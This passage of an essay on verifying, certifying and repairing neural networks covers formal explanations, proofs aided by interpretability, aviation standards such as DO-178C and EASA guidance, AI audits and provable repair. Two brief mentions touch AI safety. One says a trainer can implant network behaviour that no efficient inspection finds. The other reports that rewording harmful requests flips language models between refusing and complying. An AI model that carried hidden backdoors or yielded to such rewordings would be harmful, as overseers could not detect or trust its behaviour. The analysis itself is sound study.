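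Later work extended the comparison to "even if" explanations, such as "you would have been refused even if you had earned more". *Even-if Explanations* (2024) finds that these too are easier to compute for linear models and decision diagrams than for networks. Simple models can lose this advantage if an explanation has to ignore unrealistic inputs, such as a retired applicant aged six. *Hard to Explain* (2024) shows that if a neural network is used to filter out the unrealistic inputs, explaining even a linear model becomes as hard as explaining the network.

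### Explanations with a guarantee

People have nevertheless begun to compute guaranteed explanations for fairly large networks. The usual method goes through the inputs one at a time. For a picture, it uses a verifier to check whether the network's answer could change if one pixel, together with all the pixels already found not to matter, varied by up to a set amount. If the verifier proves that the answer cannot change, the pixel is added to those that don't matter. If it finds a counterexample, the pixel becomes part of the explanation.

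The verifier has to spend time on each pixel, so until recently the method worked only for networks with tens of ReLU neurons or with few inputs. On larger networks the verifier often timed out, and earlier methods included any pixel they could not settle in the explanation. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) gives the example of a network with about 230,000 ReLU neurons that reads handwritten digits. The older kind of explanation for one digit covered a large part of the image, so people learned very little from it.

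The method puts the unsettled pixels in a separate group, "unknown", and lets them keep varying while it tests the rest. This makes counterexamples easier to find, because more of the picture can change at once. In the same example, the pixels with a proven effect covered only a small part of the image and suggested a recognisable way of turning one digit into another.

Mistaking a stop sign for a 60 kph sign is much more dangerous than mistaking it for a no-passing sign. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets the user choose which mistake to examine. If the user chooses the 60 kph mistake, the method ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect it. It then looks for the largest group of top-ranked pixels for which a verifier can prove that changing them all by a set amount will never make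 "60 kph" score higher than "Stop".

Such explanations meet part of Beisbart's standard for understanding, which requires being able to say what would have happened if things had been slightly different. Each explanation answers infinitely many "what if" questions, while running the network again answers only one. But the answers cover only small changes to a single picture. The explanations also show which pixels matter without showing what the network computes from them, so each new picture needs a new explanation.

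### Understanding makes proofs shorter

The verifiers described so far ignore what the neurons mean. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether knowing this would help. They trained 151 very small transformers to take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest, then tried to prove how often the networks were right.

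There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so a computer can try them all. This takes about 2⁴⁷ operations (140 trillion) and gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. The amount of computation rises quickly, because each additional number in the list multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64.

The researchers then examined one of the networks. Its attention mechanism gives more weight to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and the network then copies the number that received the most attention. The researchers measured the other 150 networks and found the same mechanism. The order of the numbers hardly matters, so a proof need not try every order. The researchers also showed that they could bound the accuracy on every list by checking only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

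| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Use part of the mechanism | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2²¹ | 70% |

Understanding part of the mechanism made the proof about four million times shorter and weakened its guarantee by less than five percentage points. The shortest proof in the table is also valid, but it guarantees far less than the network achieves. No explanation accounted for every detail of the weights, and a proof must assume that the unexplained details do as much damage as possible. Gross and colleagues call these details "noise" and find that the worst-case damage can grow rapidly from one component to the next, even when the actual noise is small. Large language models have dozens of layers across which this damage could grow, and nobody has shown that the approach works at that scale.

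*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends testing an explanation by converting it into a proof of this kind, because a better explanation should give a shorter proof or a tighter bound. ARC has a similar requirement, that an explanation yield a network's accuracy from its weights. P3 is therefore partly right about reasoning. A computer can reason about a network that nobody has read, but it may be able to prove much more, or prove it much sooner, if someone has read the network.

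### The missing specification

A verifier needs an exact statement to prove. Engineers could supply one for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so "near and approaching from the left" can be written as a range for each. The inputs to a pedestrian detector are pixels. To prove that it recognises every pedestrian, an engineer would have to define which images contain one in terms of pixel values. The definition would have to include a child half hidden by a van and a person in a wheelchair at dusk, but exclude a person on a poster. Nobody can write such a definition, which would itself be a pedestrian detector.

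Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, makes the same point about recognising cats and translating English into Hindi. People use networks for these tasks because they cannot define the tasks mathematically, so proving full correctness is "an unrealistic task". An "honest answer" is at least as hard to define, because whether a chatbot's reply is honest depends on what is true, what information the model has and how the reader will interpret the reply. A rule about the words alone cannot determine all three.

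Engineers can still specify parts of what they want. Albarghouthi lists robustness, safety limits such as a maximum speed for a robot, and consistency. For example, a network that describes a scene should not place A on top of B, B on top of C and C on top of A. These properties are worth having, but a useless network can have them all. A network that detected a pedestrian in every image would be perfectly robust, because its output would never change.

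Another approach is to replace the missing definition with a network that generates images. In one set of questions from the 2026 competition, a trained image generator draws road scenes with a vehicle at a requested distance, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The winner settled 20 of the 21 questions, but such a proof covers only the scenes that the image generator can draw, which may not include, for example, a vehicle in snow.

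The sentence questions have a similar gap. They were meant to test whether a small classifier, which might screen messages to a medical chatbot, gives the same answer however someone words a sentence. The researchers converted each sentence and its rewordings into lists of 30 numbers and took the smallest box containing them all. The winner found a counterexample in 662 of the 1,080 boxes. But a point in a box need not correspond to anything a person could write, so some of these failures may never occur. The box may also miss rewordings that nobody thought of.

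A specification can also be precise but wrong. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks for which it reached an answer. Engineers then decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so the property needed correcting rather than the networks.

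Moreover, a verifier can check only the properties that someone has thought of. A modern verifier might well have shown that Pomerleau's steering network depended on the upper corners of the image, but only if someone had thought to check the corners. Deliberate concealment is a worse problem, because under standard cryptographic assumptions, a person who trains a network can implant some kinds of behaviour that no efficient inspection will find.

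When a mathematical statement is exact, a computer can check a proof of it without anyone reading the proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person reading a thousand lines a day, 250 days a year, would need 68 years to finish it. Lean's community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

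Nobody had read the whole proof, but mathematicians only had to read the short statement it proved, confirm that this was the Riemann hypothesis, and trust the checker. This would have been impossible if P3 were true of all reasoning. Engineers are in a roughly similar position with small control networks such as those in ACAS Xu, though their checkers are less trustworthy. For pedestrian detectors and chatbots, they don't have a statement to prove, and faster computers will not give them one.

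Hand-written software often lacks a complete specification too, but reviewers can partly make up for this by reading the code. They can recognise that "steer by the grass" is a bad rule without having a definition of good driving. Reading therefore matters most for tasks that nobody can specify, which are also the tasks people most often use large networks for.

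## What certification asks for and what a learned network can show

According to P3, certifying a system depends on people reading its parts. Civil aviation is a good test of this because its rules list the required evidence item by item. The main rules for software are in DO-178C, a 2011 standard that Europe uses as ED-12C.

Engineers assign software an assurance level based on what could happen if it failed, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. The level determines which of the standard's objectives the developers must meet. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, give flight control as an example of a critical function, for which the chance of failure must be no more than one in a billion per hour of operation. They add that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under the standard. This is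 true only in a narrow sense, because in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software that pushed the nose down met its requirements, but those requirements allowed it to act on readings from one faulty sensor.

### How DO-178C builds confidence in a program

The altitude program, which returns the distance between two sensor readings, is short enough to illustrate the whole process. Its developers would start with a high-level requirement, such as "The system shall report how far apart the two readings are." They would then write low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to code from without further information, such as "If reading A is higher, return A − B. Otherwise return B − A." The programmer would turn these into code.

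Traceability links connect each stage to the next, so an engineer can spot a requirement that nobody implemented or a line of code that serves no requirement. Reviewers also read the requirements and the code to check that they are accurate and consistent with each other.

Testers then write tests from the requirements, without relying on the code. One test might check that readings of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.5. Finally, the developers measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program's internal logic the tests have exercised. If the testers had written only that one test, the branch for a higher second reading would never have run, and somebody would have to find out why. A test or a requirement might be missing, or the branch might do something that nobody asked for. Developers measure coverage to find code that the requirements and tests don't account for, not to measure whether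 the program is correct.

The standard uses three measures of coverage, which get stricter as the level rises. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires showing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a warning should sound if an aircraft is descending fast and is close to the ground. Three tests are enough. In the first, both conditions hold and the warning sounds. In each of the other two, a different condition fails and the warning stays silent.

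### Where the steps fail for a network

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) compares the standard's objectives with what developers could show for a trained network. The first difficulties arise with the low-level requirements.

A network that looks for debris on a runway can have ordinary high-level requirements, such as how small an object it must detect and from how far away. But debris is as hard to define as a pedestrian, so labelled pictures take the place of low-level requirements, and engineers have to ask whether the pictures are complete. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency accepts, in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026), that the behaviour of such systems may be hard to describe fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones.

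Tracing also fails for learned networks. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to link the values of weights to particular functions. Darren Cofer, an engineer at the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, goes further in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), calling the traceability objectives "irrelevant" for networks because neither the weights nor the lines of code represent design choices. The code that runs a network can be traced, but only to a requirement such as "multiply each input by its weight and add up the results". That link is the same for a debris detector and a network that steers by the grass, so it doesn't show what either has learned.

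Reviewers can check a neural network's arithmetic, but Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that people cannot review the network itself for accuracy or consistency. Partly for this reason, Reliable Robotics, which is automating a small cargo aircraft, uses conventional code rather than machine learning for everything critical to flight. In a talk reported in Aerospace America's *AI Assurance and the Future of Aviation Operations*, the company's Brandon Suarez described certification as convincing "a disinterested smart person" that the work is correct, which he could not do without being able to explain what the software does. His more practical reason was that a start-up cannot afford to go through certification when there are no rules to follow.

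Coverage fails in a different way, because a network passes too easily. The hidden layer of the six-weight network, which computes the same distance as the altitude program, could run on this code:

```
for neuron in hidden_layer:
    total = weighted_sum(neuron, inputs)
    if total > 0:
        result[neuron] = total
    else:
        result[neuron] = 0
```

For inputs of 0.9 and 0.4, the first neuron's total is 0.5 and the second's is −0.5, so the loop takes the "if" branch once and the "else" branch once. This single test runs every statement and makes the decision come out both ways. Because the decision has only one condition, the test also satisfies MC/DC. It therefore scores 100% on all three measures, including the one for level A. In a large network, almost any input does the same, because some of the thousands of totals will be positive and others will not. Dmitriev and colleagues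 cite an earlier experiment in which one randomly chosen input covered all of a network's code.

Suppose training had left the network's last weight at −1 instead of 1. The test would still pass, because the second neuron gives 0 and its outgoing weight has no effect. But inputs of 0.2 and 0.8 would give −0.6, a negative distance, and nothing in the coverage report would point to the error. In the altitude program, the same mistake would be in the branch that never ran, and the report would show developers that this branch had not been tested.

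Researchers have proposed measures that count neurons instead of lines of code, for example by requiring each neuron to be positive in one test and zero in another. That would catch the fault here, because it forces a second test with the inputs swapped. It is much weaker in a larger network, where the result depends on which neurons are positive together. Two tests could in principle switch each of 300 neurons both on and off while covering only two of up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Dmitriev and colleagues describe such new methods as often still at an early stage.

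### Which of these failures opacity causes

If interpretability researchers had succeeded completely, an engineer could look up what every neuron in the debris detector does and how the neurons combine.

Review would then work, because a reviewer could spot a rule like "steer by the grass". Tracing would work only in part, because some of the detector's parts might respond to the shadows that objects cast, which no requirement mentions. DO-178C already covers such cases as derived requirements. These come from the design and not from a higher requirement, and developers must report them to the engineers who assess the system's safety. A readable network might produce thousands of them, which would be tedious but not a new kind of problem.

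Even if an engineer knew what every weight did, the low-level requirements would still be missing. The engineer would know exactly what the network classifies as debris, but would need a definition of debris, or more labelled pictures, to decide whether those classifications are correct. The requirements are missing because nobody can define the task, which is also why the network was trained on examples.

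Coverage also fails for a third reason. It measures how the code branches, but a network's behaviour depends on its stored numbers. The same can be true of hand-written software. A program that looks up fuel flow in a table of a million entries needs only a few lines of code, and one test covers all those lines even if half the entries are wrong. When developers keep such data in a separate file, DO-178C requires them to verify all the behaviour that results from it. They can check a table entry by entry, because a wrong entry affects only its own case. Dmitriev and colleagues consider such verification impossible for a large network's weights. Each weight affects the result for a great many inputs, so developers can't check the weights one at a time.

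P3 is therefore right about review, and mostly right about tracing. But even if an authority could make all networks readable, it would still need another way to judge whether the requirements are complete and the tests sufficient.

### Software that nobody has to read

The standard does not require all this evidence for all software. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that developers could certify a network under the current rules at level D, which covers functions whose failure would have only minor effects.

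They propose that engineers train the network before the software process begins and hand it over as a set of low-level requirements. A trained network specifies its arithmetic exactly, so a programmer can write code from it. Aircraft developers already treat diagrams of control systems this way. At level D, the standard has no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage. Developers must still write the high-level requirements in ordinary language, test the program against them with normal and abnormal inputs, and run it on the computer it will use in flight. Record-keeping and quality assurance also apply, but they are much the same for any technology.

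This approach puts the unreadable part where nobody has to inspect it, but at level D the standard doesn't require anyone to inspect the inner workings of ordinary software either. Cofer describes software at this level as a "black box", which developers test against its requirements while showing very little about how it works and nothing about unintended functions. At level C, the unreadable part would be a problem, because the network would count as requirements and reviewers would have to check it for accuracy.

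So P3 is false for certification at level D, even under a standard that predates the current use of neural networks. It becomes true as the possible harm increases and authorities want to know what the software might do besides pass its tests.

### What regulators want to see instead

For higher levels, the authorities agree that they need something new. According to *Technical Discipline*, a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) page about its work on machine learning, assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". EASA's 2024 guidance lists the limits of human comprehension as a challenge, along with unrepresentative data and unintended behaviour.

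EASA's answer is learning assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote its definition, which covers all the planned steps that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished network must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and continue to do so on new and slightly disturbed inputs. The evidence concerns data, training and results, and need not cover individual weights.

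Developers first describe the conditions in which the network is meant to operate, called its operational design domain. If the inputs are a few numbers, this can be a range for each, but for a network that uses a camera it has to cover things like weather and lighting. Developers then collect data, show that it covers the domain and is correctly labelled, and keep a separate set for testing. They also have to record how they produced each version of the network, so that if it fails, someone can trace it back to the data and training run it came from. This is a kind of traceability, but it doesn't show what any individual weight is for.

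Cofer lists three ways a trained network might surprise its developers. It could go wrong on new inputs between the training examples, on small disturbances of familiar inputs, or near the edge of its domain. Cofer calls the absence of these faults generalization, stability and robustness, respectively. (Researchers who verify networks usually use "robustness" for what Cofer calls stability.) For generalization, EASA wants a calculated numerical limit on how badly the network could do on new inputs.

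Such a limit normally assumes that the new inputs come from the same source as the examples, and Pomerleau's steering network shows why that assumption matters. If its test images had come from the same two miles of grassy roadside as its training images, any limit based on them would have looked excellent. Someone could have spotted the problem by comparing the images with a list of the roadsides the vehicle would meet, but only if they had thought to list roadsides. A domain described as "divided four-lane highways in good weather" includes the bridge, but nobody reading that description would have a reason to look for it.

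Aviation engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with design going down from the system's requirements to its code and testing going back up from the code to the whole system. For a neural network, they draw a W. The first V covers collecting data, training the network and verifying the result, and the second covers installing the trained network on the aircraft and verifying it again. Developers have to repeat the verification because they train networks on powerful computers and then convert them for the much smaller ones on board, where differences in software or rounding can change the outputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that testing the parts separately can't show that the converted network is faithful to the original, so engineers have to check this after putting the parts together.

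EASA also requires explanations, and it distinguishes those for developers and inspectors from those for users. An engineer investigating a wrong output needs technical detail and may have weeks to study it, while a pilot needs to know within seconds what the system recommends and whether to rely on it. For developers, Bezzecchi and colleagues mention choosing designs that are easier to interpret, extracting approximate rules, and drawing heatmaps that mark the parts of an image that most affected an output. Where full insight into the network's logic isn't possible, EASA expects the applicant to compensate with additional safety measures.

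### Where the rules stood in December 2026

None of the three main documents was final at the start of December 2026.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Published in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had yet to publish its responses in September |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Guidance for more kinds of AI and for advanced automation | Published in June 2026. Comments closed on 12 August |
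| ED-324/ARP6983, from EUROCAE and SAE International | A joint industry standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |

The proposed amendment is the only one of these that could become regulation. EASA wrote it in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist or cooperate with people, and that a second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. Until then, EASA sets special conditions for each application.

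The Concept Paper is guidance. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error; symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules; and "Level 3" systems, which might operate with no person present. EASA's numbered levels describe how much control a person has. They are separate from the lettered assurance levels, which depend on how much harm a failure could do.

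ED-324/ARP6983 matters most to engineers, since it is meant to do for networks what DO-178C does for ordinary software. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. But the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of the end of December, with a companion document on applying the standard to real cases due in mid-2027.

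Its first edition will also be narrow. It covers only networks that are trained on labelled examples and then frozen, so they don't learn while in use. Developers cannot use it for functions that the safety assessment puts at level A or B, where a failure could cause a crash or serious injuries. EASA has likewise said that it will not accept networks at those levels at first. Developers can't get round this by making the network a small part of a larger system, because the network must meet the full demands of the level the assessment assigns it.

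Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute EASA's limit to a lack of operating experience and of accepted methods. The limit might be too cautious for some networks. Verifiers have proved exact properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, but nobody could do the same for a pedestrian detector, and the lettered levels do not distinguish between them. However, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a June 2026 research report that followed three years of work, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

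### The FAA's objection

The FAA took part in the joint committee, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it thinks the draft standard puts too much emphasis on how developers make a network and not enough on evaluating the resulting network.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described what it would like to measure in the finished network:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
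- how it behaves inside its domain, and outside it
- how large an error to expect on new inputs, and with what statistical confidence
- how much its output changes when an input changes slightly
- whether the data covers every valid input

Applicants would set a requirement for each of these and then show that the deployed system meets it.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 by the same process, and the copies still differed in how well they handled pixelated pictures. This supports the FAA's position, because even a perfect record of the process would not distinguish the best copy from the worst. DO-178C also regulates the development process heavily, but that process includes people reading the finished code. A record of good practice is weaker evidence about a product that nobody can read.

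The FAA's measurements also have a weakness, because most of them depend on the test data. To judge that data, an authority has to ask how the developers chose it, which is a question about process. The two authorities therefore differ in emphasis, and an applicant will probably need both kinds of evidence. The difference could still be expensive, and Bezzecchi and colleagues, who all work for aerospace manufacturers, warn that companies may have to certify the same product twice if the authorities do not converge.

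### The Collins cruise-level adviser

While the Europeans were writing general guidance, the FAA asked companies to bring it real projects. The best-documented project is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot. An existing algorithm could do this but needed a lot of computing, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network.

Collins picked the function because it was undemanding. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Kyle Ford of Collins as saying that the adviser was not a new capability and that "the goal was to test the certification path itself". The function is at level D because it only makes recommendations and the pilot decides. EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough to make a system safe, and a pilot might well get used to accepting whatever altitude appears. In this case, though, a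 poor recommendation would mostly waste fuel, and air traffic controllers still have to approve a change of altitude.

The company gave the FAA a white paper with three kinds of evidence. It described the network's design and the conditions in which it would operate. It explained where the training data came from, how Collins had prepared it, and which tools and settings Collins had used in training. It also reported tests of whether the finished network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability. The network was not held to a lower standard for being only one component of a larger product.

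After more than a year of work, the two sides agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing regulations. The FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, a document it uses to settle new questions in a particular project. The agreement applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum standards for types of aircraft equipment.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, including Cofer of Collins, conclude from the project that new machine-learning methods "can be certified under existing processes". This is somewhat stronger than the outcome supports. The issue paper establishes what evidence the FAA would accept but does not approve a product, so a company still has to supply that evidence for the equipment it wants to sell.

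The adviser also avoids both of the main difficulties. Level D does not require anyone to read the network, as Dmitriev and colleagues had pointed out. And because an algorithm for the task already existed, engineers could in principle calculate the right answer for any input and compare it with the network's, whereas the specification for a debris detector is implicit in the data.

Cofer has suggested a second way to start, which would test P3 harder. A network with a few numerical inputs, each with a known range, might qualify even for level A if its developers followed a full learning-assurance process and justified the claim that it has no unintended behaviour. They could justify that claim with formal proofs, or with tests dense enough to leave no meaningful gaps. Cofer's slides include a trial of the proof method on a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. The verifier confirmed that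 the aircraft always turns away from another flying in the same direction within 2,750 metres. It also found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

Reviewers of ordinary code hope to achieve that result by reading, and here a computer achieved it without anyone understanding the weights. But Cofer made the suggestion in 2023, and the current drafts do not allow it because they exclude level A for networks of any size. Cofer also expected that complex networks, such as those that process images, could not yet meet these demands. Companies therefore want to use networks for functions they cannot yet certify. On Cofer's chart of possible applications, the simple functions are ones that conventional software can already perform, and machine learning only saves memory or computing time. Networks are most useful for perception,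 which is the hardest function to verify.

### Models without a fixed job

All this evidence depends on the network having a stated function. The cruise-level adviser has one, and so does a debris detector, even if nobody can define debris. A general-purpose language model may write a poem for one user and check a drug dose for the next. Its operating domain is anything a person might type, and the harm from a mistake ranges from none to fatal. An engineer therefore could not assign it an assurance level without first knowing the use. An authority might be able to certify a product that uses such a model for one narrow task, but no certificate comparable to those in aviation exists for the model itself.

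Levy and Perl reviewed general AI rules in the European Union, China and the United States and found that no major framework defines acceptable risk as a number or provides a technical method for checking it. The EU's AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a figure that has no direct connection to how often a model does harm.

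Levy and Perl propose an approach borrowed from aviation, in which an authority would first decide what probability of failure is acceptable and for which inputs. A statistical tool called RoMA would then estimate whether a system meets that limit. RoMA makes many small random changes to an input and, for each changed input, records the highest score the network gives to any wrong answer. It fits a bell curve to these scores and uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would score above a set threshold. RoMA doesn't use the network's weights, so a company could have a model tested without revealing them. On the ACAS Xu networks, its estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes to compute, while exact calculation took hours.

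The proposal usefully separates a political decision, how much risk to accept, from a technical one, but it would be hard to apply to chatbots. RoMA starts from inputs that the network gets right and estimates how easily small changes would make the answer wrong. This works for a stop sign, but nobody has a list of right and wrong answers for most of what people ask a chatbot. The bell curve is another problem because, as Levy and Perl acknowledge, scores don't always follow one. For a failure that should happen once in a billion cases, the estimate depends almost entirely on the far end of the curve, where there are few or no observations to check it against.

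Chatbots are also still far too inconsistent for such precision to matter. Levy and Perl cite an experiment in which small changes to the form of a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20% of the time. A model could pass a safety test with one wording and fail it with another, so a pass is weak evidence of safety unless the testers have tried many wordings.

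Governments have begun to ask for outside auditors anyway. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement commitments that companies signed in September. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the commitments as voluntary in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

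An auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, for example whether it ran the tests it promised and whether anyone could overrule the safety team, or can examine a model and judge whether it is safe enough for some purpose. The January standards concern internal controls, so they cover the first kind of audit. Checking procedures is useful because a company that skips its own tests will probably have a safe model only by luck. But these checks provide evidence about process, which the FAA considers insufficient even for a small network that advises pilots on altitude.

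The second job would require someone to specify the purpose, the acceptable rate of failure and the evidence needed to show that this rate is met. Hiring an auditor by 31 December settles none of these. The minimum standards are also due a month after the companies will have hired their auditors. An auditor could truthfully report that a company's controls meet those standards without having found that any of its models is safe to use.

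## Repairing a network without breaking the rest

According to P3, correcting a fault that an auditor or a test finds in a system also depends on people reading the system's parts.

Suppose the altitude program returned a wrong distance whenever sensor A read higher. An engineer could correct one line in the branch for that case and see from the condition above it which other readings the correction affects. Programmers do introduce new bugs this way, especially in old code, so they rerun their old tests after every change. But they know which line to start from and can read the code that depends on it.

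### What counts as a repair

Engineers want more from a repair than the right answer on the input that revealed the fault. A good repair meets three conditions:

- The network gives the right output for the inputs known to be faulty.
- It also gives the right output for similar inputs that nobody has listed.
- It behaves as before on everything else.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, call these efficacy, generalization and locality, and add that the repair should not take too long.

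The conditions can conflict even in the six-weight network, y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1). For inputs of 1 and 0 it gives 1. Suppose the engineers decide that this should be 0.8. On that input the first hidden neuron gives 1 and the second gives 0, so the output equals the first neuron's outgoing weight. If only the two outgoing weights may change, the smallest repair cuts that weight from 1 to 0.8. Cutting the weight from x1 into the first neuron to 0.8 fixes the same input with a change of the same size, but the two repairs have different effects elsewhere:

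| Inputs | Original output | Outgoing weight cut to 0.8 | Incoming weight cut to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| (0.9, 0.8) | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neither repair affects any input with x2 larger than x1, because the first neuron gives 0 there.

Whether the new output of 0.4 for (0.5, 0) is a side effect depends on why the old output of 1 for (1, 0) was wrong. If the network overstated every distance by a quarter, 0.4 is correct, and the repair has missed a similar fault at (0, 1), which should also now give 0.8. If the cockpit display cannot show anything above 0.8, then 0.5 was correct and the repair has damaged it. A programmer would settle this by writing either "multiply the distance by 0.8" or "return the distance or 0.8, whichever is smaller". The single corrected example, (1, 0)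 with the answer 0.8, fits both rules.

### Why retraining gives no guarantee

Retraining a network with corrected examples added is the obvious way to repair it, but this doesn't guarantee that the network will get any particular example right, because training lowers the total error over all the examples.

Suppose training may change only the first neuron's outgoing weight, v, and has two examples: (1, 0) with the new answer, 0.8, and (0.5, 0) with its old answer, 0.5. The network's outputs are v and 0.5v, so the total squared error is

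(v − 0.8)² + (0.5v − 0.5)²

This is lowest when v is 0.84, which gives outputs of 0.84 and 0.42. The fault is smaller but still there, and an answer that used to be right is now wrong. A larger network has more weights to adjust and can often fit both examples, but its outputs for other inputs may change in ways nobody chose.

Retraining also needs the original examples, which a company may have lost or deleted for privacy reasons. Fine-tuning doesn't need them, because it trains the finished network further on the new examples only, but nothing in that training preserves the old behaviour. In the small case above, fine-tuning on (1, 0) alone would bring v to 0.8 and the output at (0.5, 0) to 0.4.

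Both methods depend heavily on settings such as the size of the training steps. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that when an attempt fails, engineers cannot tell whether the repair is impossible or they picked the wrong settings. Pomerleau had this problem after speckled images failed to fix his steering network.

A repair can also succeed by most people's standards and still leave a network worse off. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation*, give a formula for this. If a share q of the inputs in some region were right beforehand, and the repair fixes a share f of the wrong ones and breaks a share b of the right ones, the share that is right afterwards is

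q(1 − b) + (1 − q)f

If a network is right 99% of the time, a repair that fixes 90% of its errors but breaks 1% of its correct answers lowers its accuracy slightly, to 98.91%. The more accurate a network is before the repair, the smaller the share of its correct answers the repair can break without lowering overall accuracy.

### Repair by linear programming

Katz observed in a 2020 paper that finding a fault does not show how to correct it. *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, which Katz wrote with Goldberger and colleagues the same year, treats the changes to one layer's weights as unknowns. A verifier searches for a change of limited size that gives the required outputs, and the limit is tightened repeatedly to find the smallest such change. The method comes with a guarantee, but Sotoudeh and Thakur report that on a collision-avoidance network it repaired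 only three inputs even after running for days. A follow-up by Refaeli and Katz, *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), splits the network into parts so that several layers can change at once.

The search is slow because changing a weight can switch a neuron on or off. If w is the weight from x1 into the first neuron, then for inputs of 0.9 and 0.8 the neuron outputs 0.9w − 0.8 when w is above about 0.89, and 0 otherwise. A solver has to consider both cases, and with many neurons and many inputs the number of combinations becomes huge, as it does in verification.

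Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the problem by making two copies of the network. One stays frozen and only determines which neurons are on for a given input. The other uses that on-off pattern to calculate the values. Both copies start with the same weights, so the pair behaves exactly like the original network. The engineer then changes one layer of the second copy. Because this can't alter the on-off pattern, the output changes linearly with that layer's weights, and each requirement on the output becomes a linear inequality. Linear programming, a fast and standard technique, then finds the smallest change to the layer that satisfies all the inequalities, or proves that none exists.

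That proof is useful in itself. Suppose the engineers require an output of 0.8 at (1, 0) and also require that the output at (0.5, 0) stay at 0.5. If they may change only the outgoing weights, the first requirement means v = 0.8, while the second means 0.5v = 0.5, or v = 1. Linear programming would show that the two requirements are incompatible. Retraining would have produced v = 0.84 without any sign that the task was impossible.

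The method can also cover infinitely many inputs. In any region where the on-off pattern stays the same, the output is a linear function of the inputs, so if it is acceptable at the region's corners, it is acceptable everywhere inside. For instance, the outputs at (0.5, 0) and (1, 0) determine the output at every point on the line between them. The engineer therefore lists the corners and repairs the outputs there.

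However, a network with two copies can give a negative distance, whereas the original could give only positive distances or 0. Suppose we cut w to 0.8 in this kind of network, and the inputs are 0.9 and 0.8. The frozen copy still has the first neuron on, because 0.9 − 0.8 is positive. The other copy calculates 0.72 − 0.8 = −0.08 and passes it on, with no ReLU to turn it into 0. Any earlier proof about the network would therefore need to be redone with a verifier that can handle the two-copy design. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) later removed the need for a second copy.

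### What the guarantee covers

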